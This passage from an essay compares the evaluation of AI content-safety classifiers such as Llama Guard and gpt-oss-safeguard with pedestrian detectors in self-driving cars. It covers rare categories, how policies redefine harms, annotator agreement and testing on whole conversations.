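Rare categories also cause trouble in both fields. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled prompts and replies, but only 89 of the prompts concerned self-harm. They set aside a quarter of the data for testing, which would put about 22 of those prompts in the test set, so missing one would lower recall by more than four percentage points. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues raised the share of self-harm in their sample from 0.09% to 1.85% by selecting production data that an earlier classifier had flagged or scored with low confidence.

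nuScenes marks wheelchair users as void, so detecting them neither raises nor lowers the score. Deleting a category from Llama Guard's list instead makes "safe" the correct answer for texts in that category, so flagging them is an error. A reader of the list can at least tell which harms the classifier is supposed to ignore.

### Where the two fields differ

A car's stopping distance limits how many consecutive images its detector can miss a pedestrian in, but no similar formula links a harmful reply about poison that a classifier misses to a death. The harm depends on who reads the reply, what they intend and what they could have found elsewhere, none of which can be determined from the text. A developer can still weigh missed harmful replies against wrongly blocked ones when setting the classifier's threshold, but that weighting is a judgement that can't be checked against a physical quantity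 like stopping distance.

The author of a content policy also has more freedom to redefine a category than a car maker does. A service for children can ban sexual content that a service for adults permits, and both policies can be right. AILuminate lets its users leave out sexual content and specialised advice where those hazards don't apply. A car maker, by contrast, still has to avoid hitting people on scooters if it stops counting them as pedestrians. The policy author's freedom has limits, because narrowing a platform's definition of self-harm doesn't protect the people who read what the platform now allows.

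People also adapt their wording to a classifier, so recall measured on last year's messages can overstate current recall even if the software stays the same. Traffic changes too, as it did when hoverboards appeared, but not in response to the detector, since pedestrians have little reason to evade it.

Finally, a developer can change a written policy in minutes, and a classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard will apply the new version to the next message, whereas a detector trained on boxes needs new labels and retraining. The developer still has to relabel the test set under the new policy to find out whether the classifier applies it correctly. Reasoning about a policy also takes time, so OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant texts to its reasoning model, sometimes after the user has seen the reply. Such a model could label recorded driving images, but it would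 hardly be fast enough to decide whether a car moving at 14 m/s should brake.

### What each field could borrow

Perception teams could test annotation guidelines the way Dong and colleagues test policies. Suppose 30 annotators apply the rule "a pedestrian is a person on foot" to a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down. If they split evenly, the score is 1. Under the rule "at least one foot on the ground", perhaps 29 agree, and the score falls to 0.13. But the second rule would also score close to 0 for a man in a wheelchair with his feet on the footrests, because nearly all the annotators would label him a rider. A low score shows only that annotators read the rule alike, so the team also has to check that their reading is the one it wants. AILuminate's practice of writing acceptable and unacceptable examples side by side would help with that check.

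Designers of harm classifiers could separate describing a reply from deciding whether to block it, just as a perception function identifies a skateboarder while a separate table gives the skateboarder's legal status. The classifier could record that a reply contains a method, a dose, encouragement or a fictional speaker, and each platform could keep its own table of which combinations to block. The recorded features would remain valid when a platform changed its policy.

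A chatbot can also choose a response that is safe under every reading, just as a cautious planner that can't tell a pedestrian from a cyclist chooses an action that is safe for both. For the novelist, it could describe the brother's illness and the doctor's mistake without giving a dose, which would be acceptable under all three definitions.

Harm classifiers could also be tested on sequences, as pedestrian detectors need to be. AILuminate evaluates one prompt and one reply at a time, and Ghosh and colleagues leave longer conversations to later versions. A user's messages may slowly become more desperate without any one of them meeting the definition of self-harm, so a classifier with high recall on single messages could still miss that user for the whole conversation.
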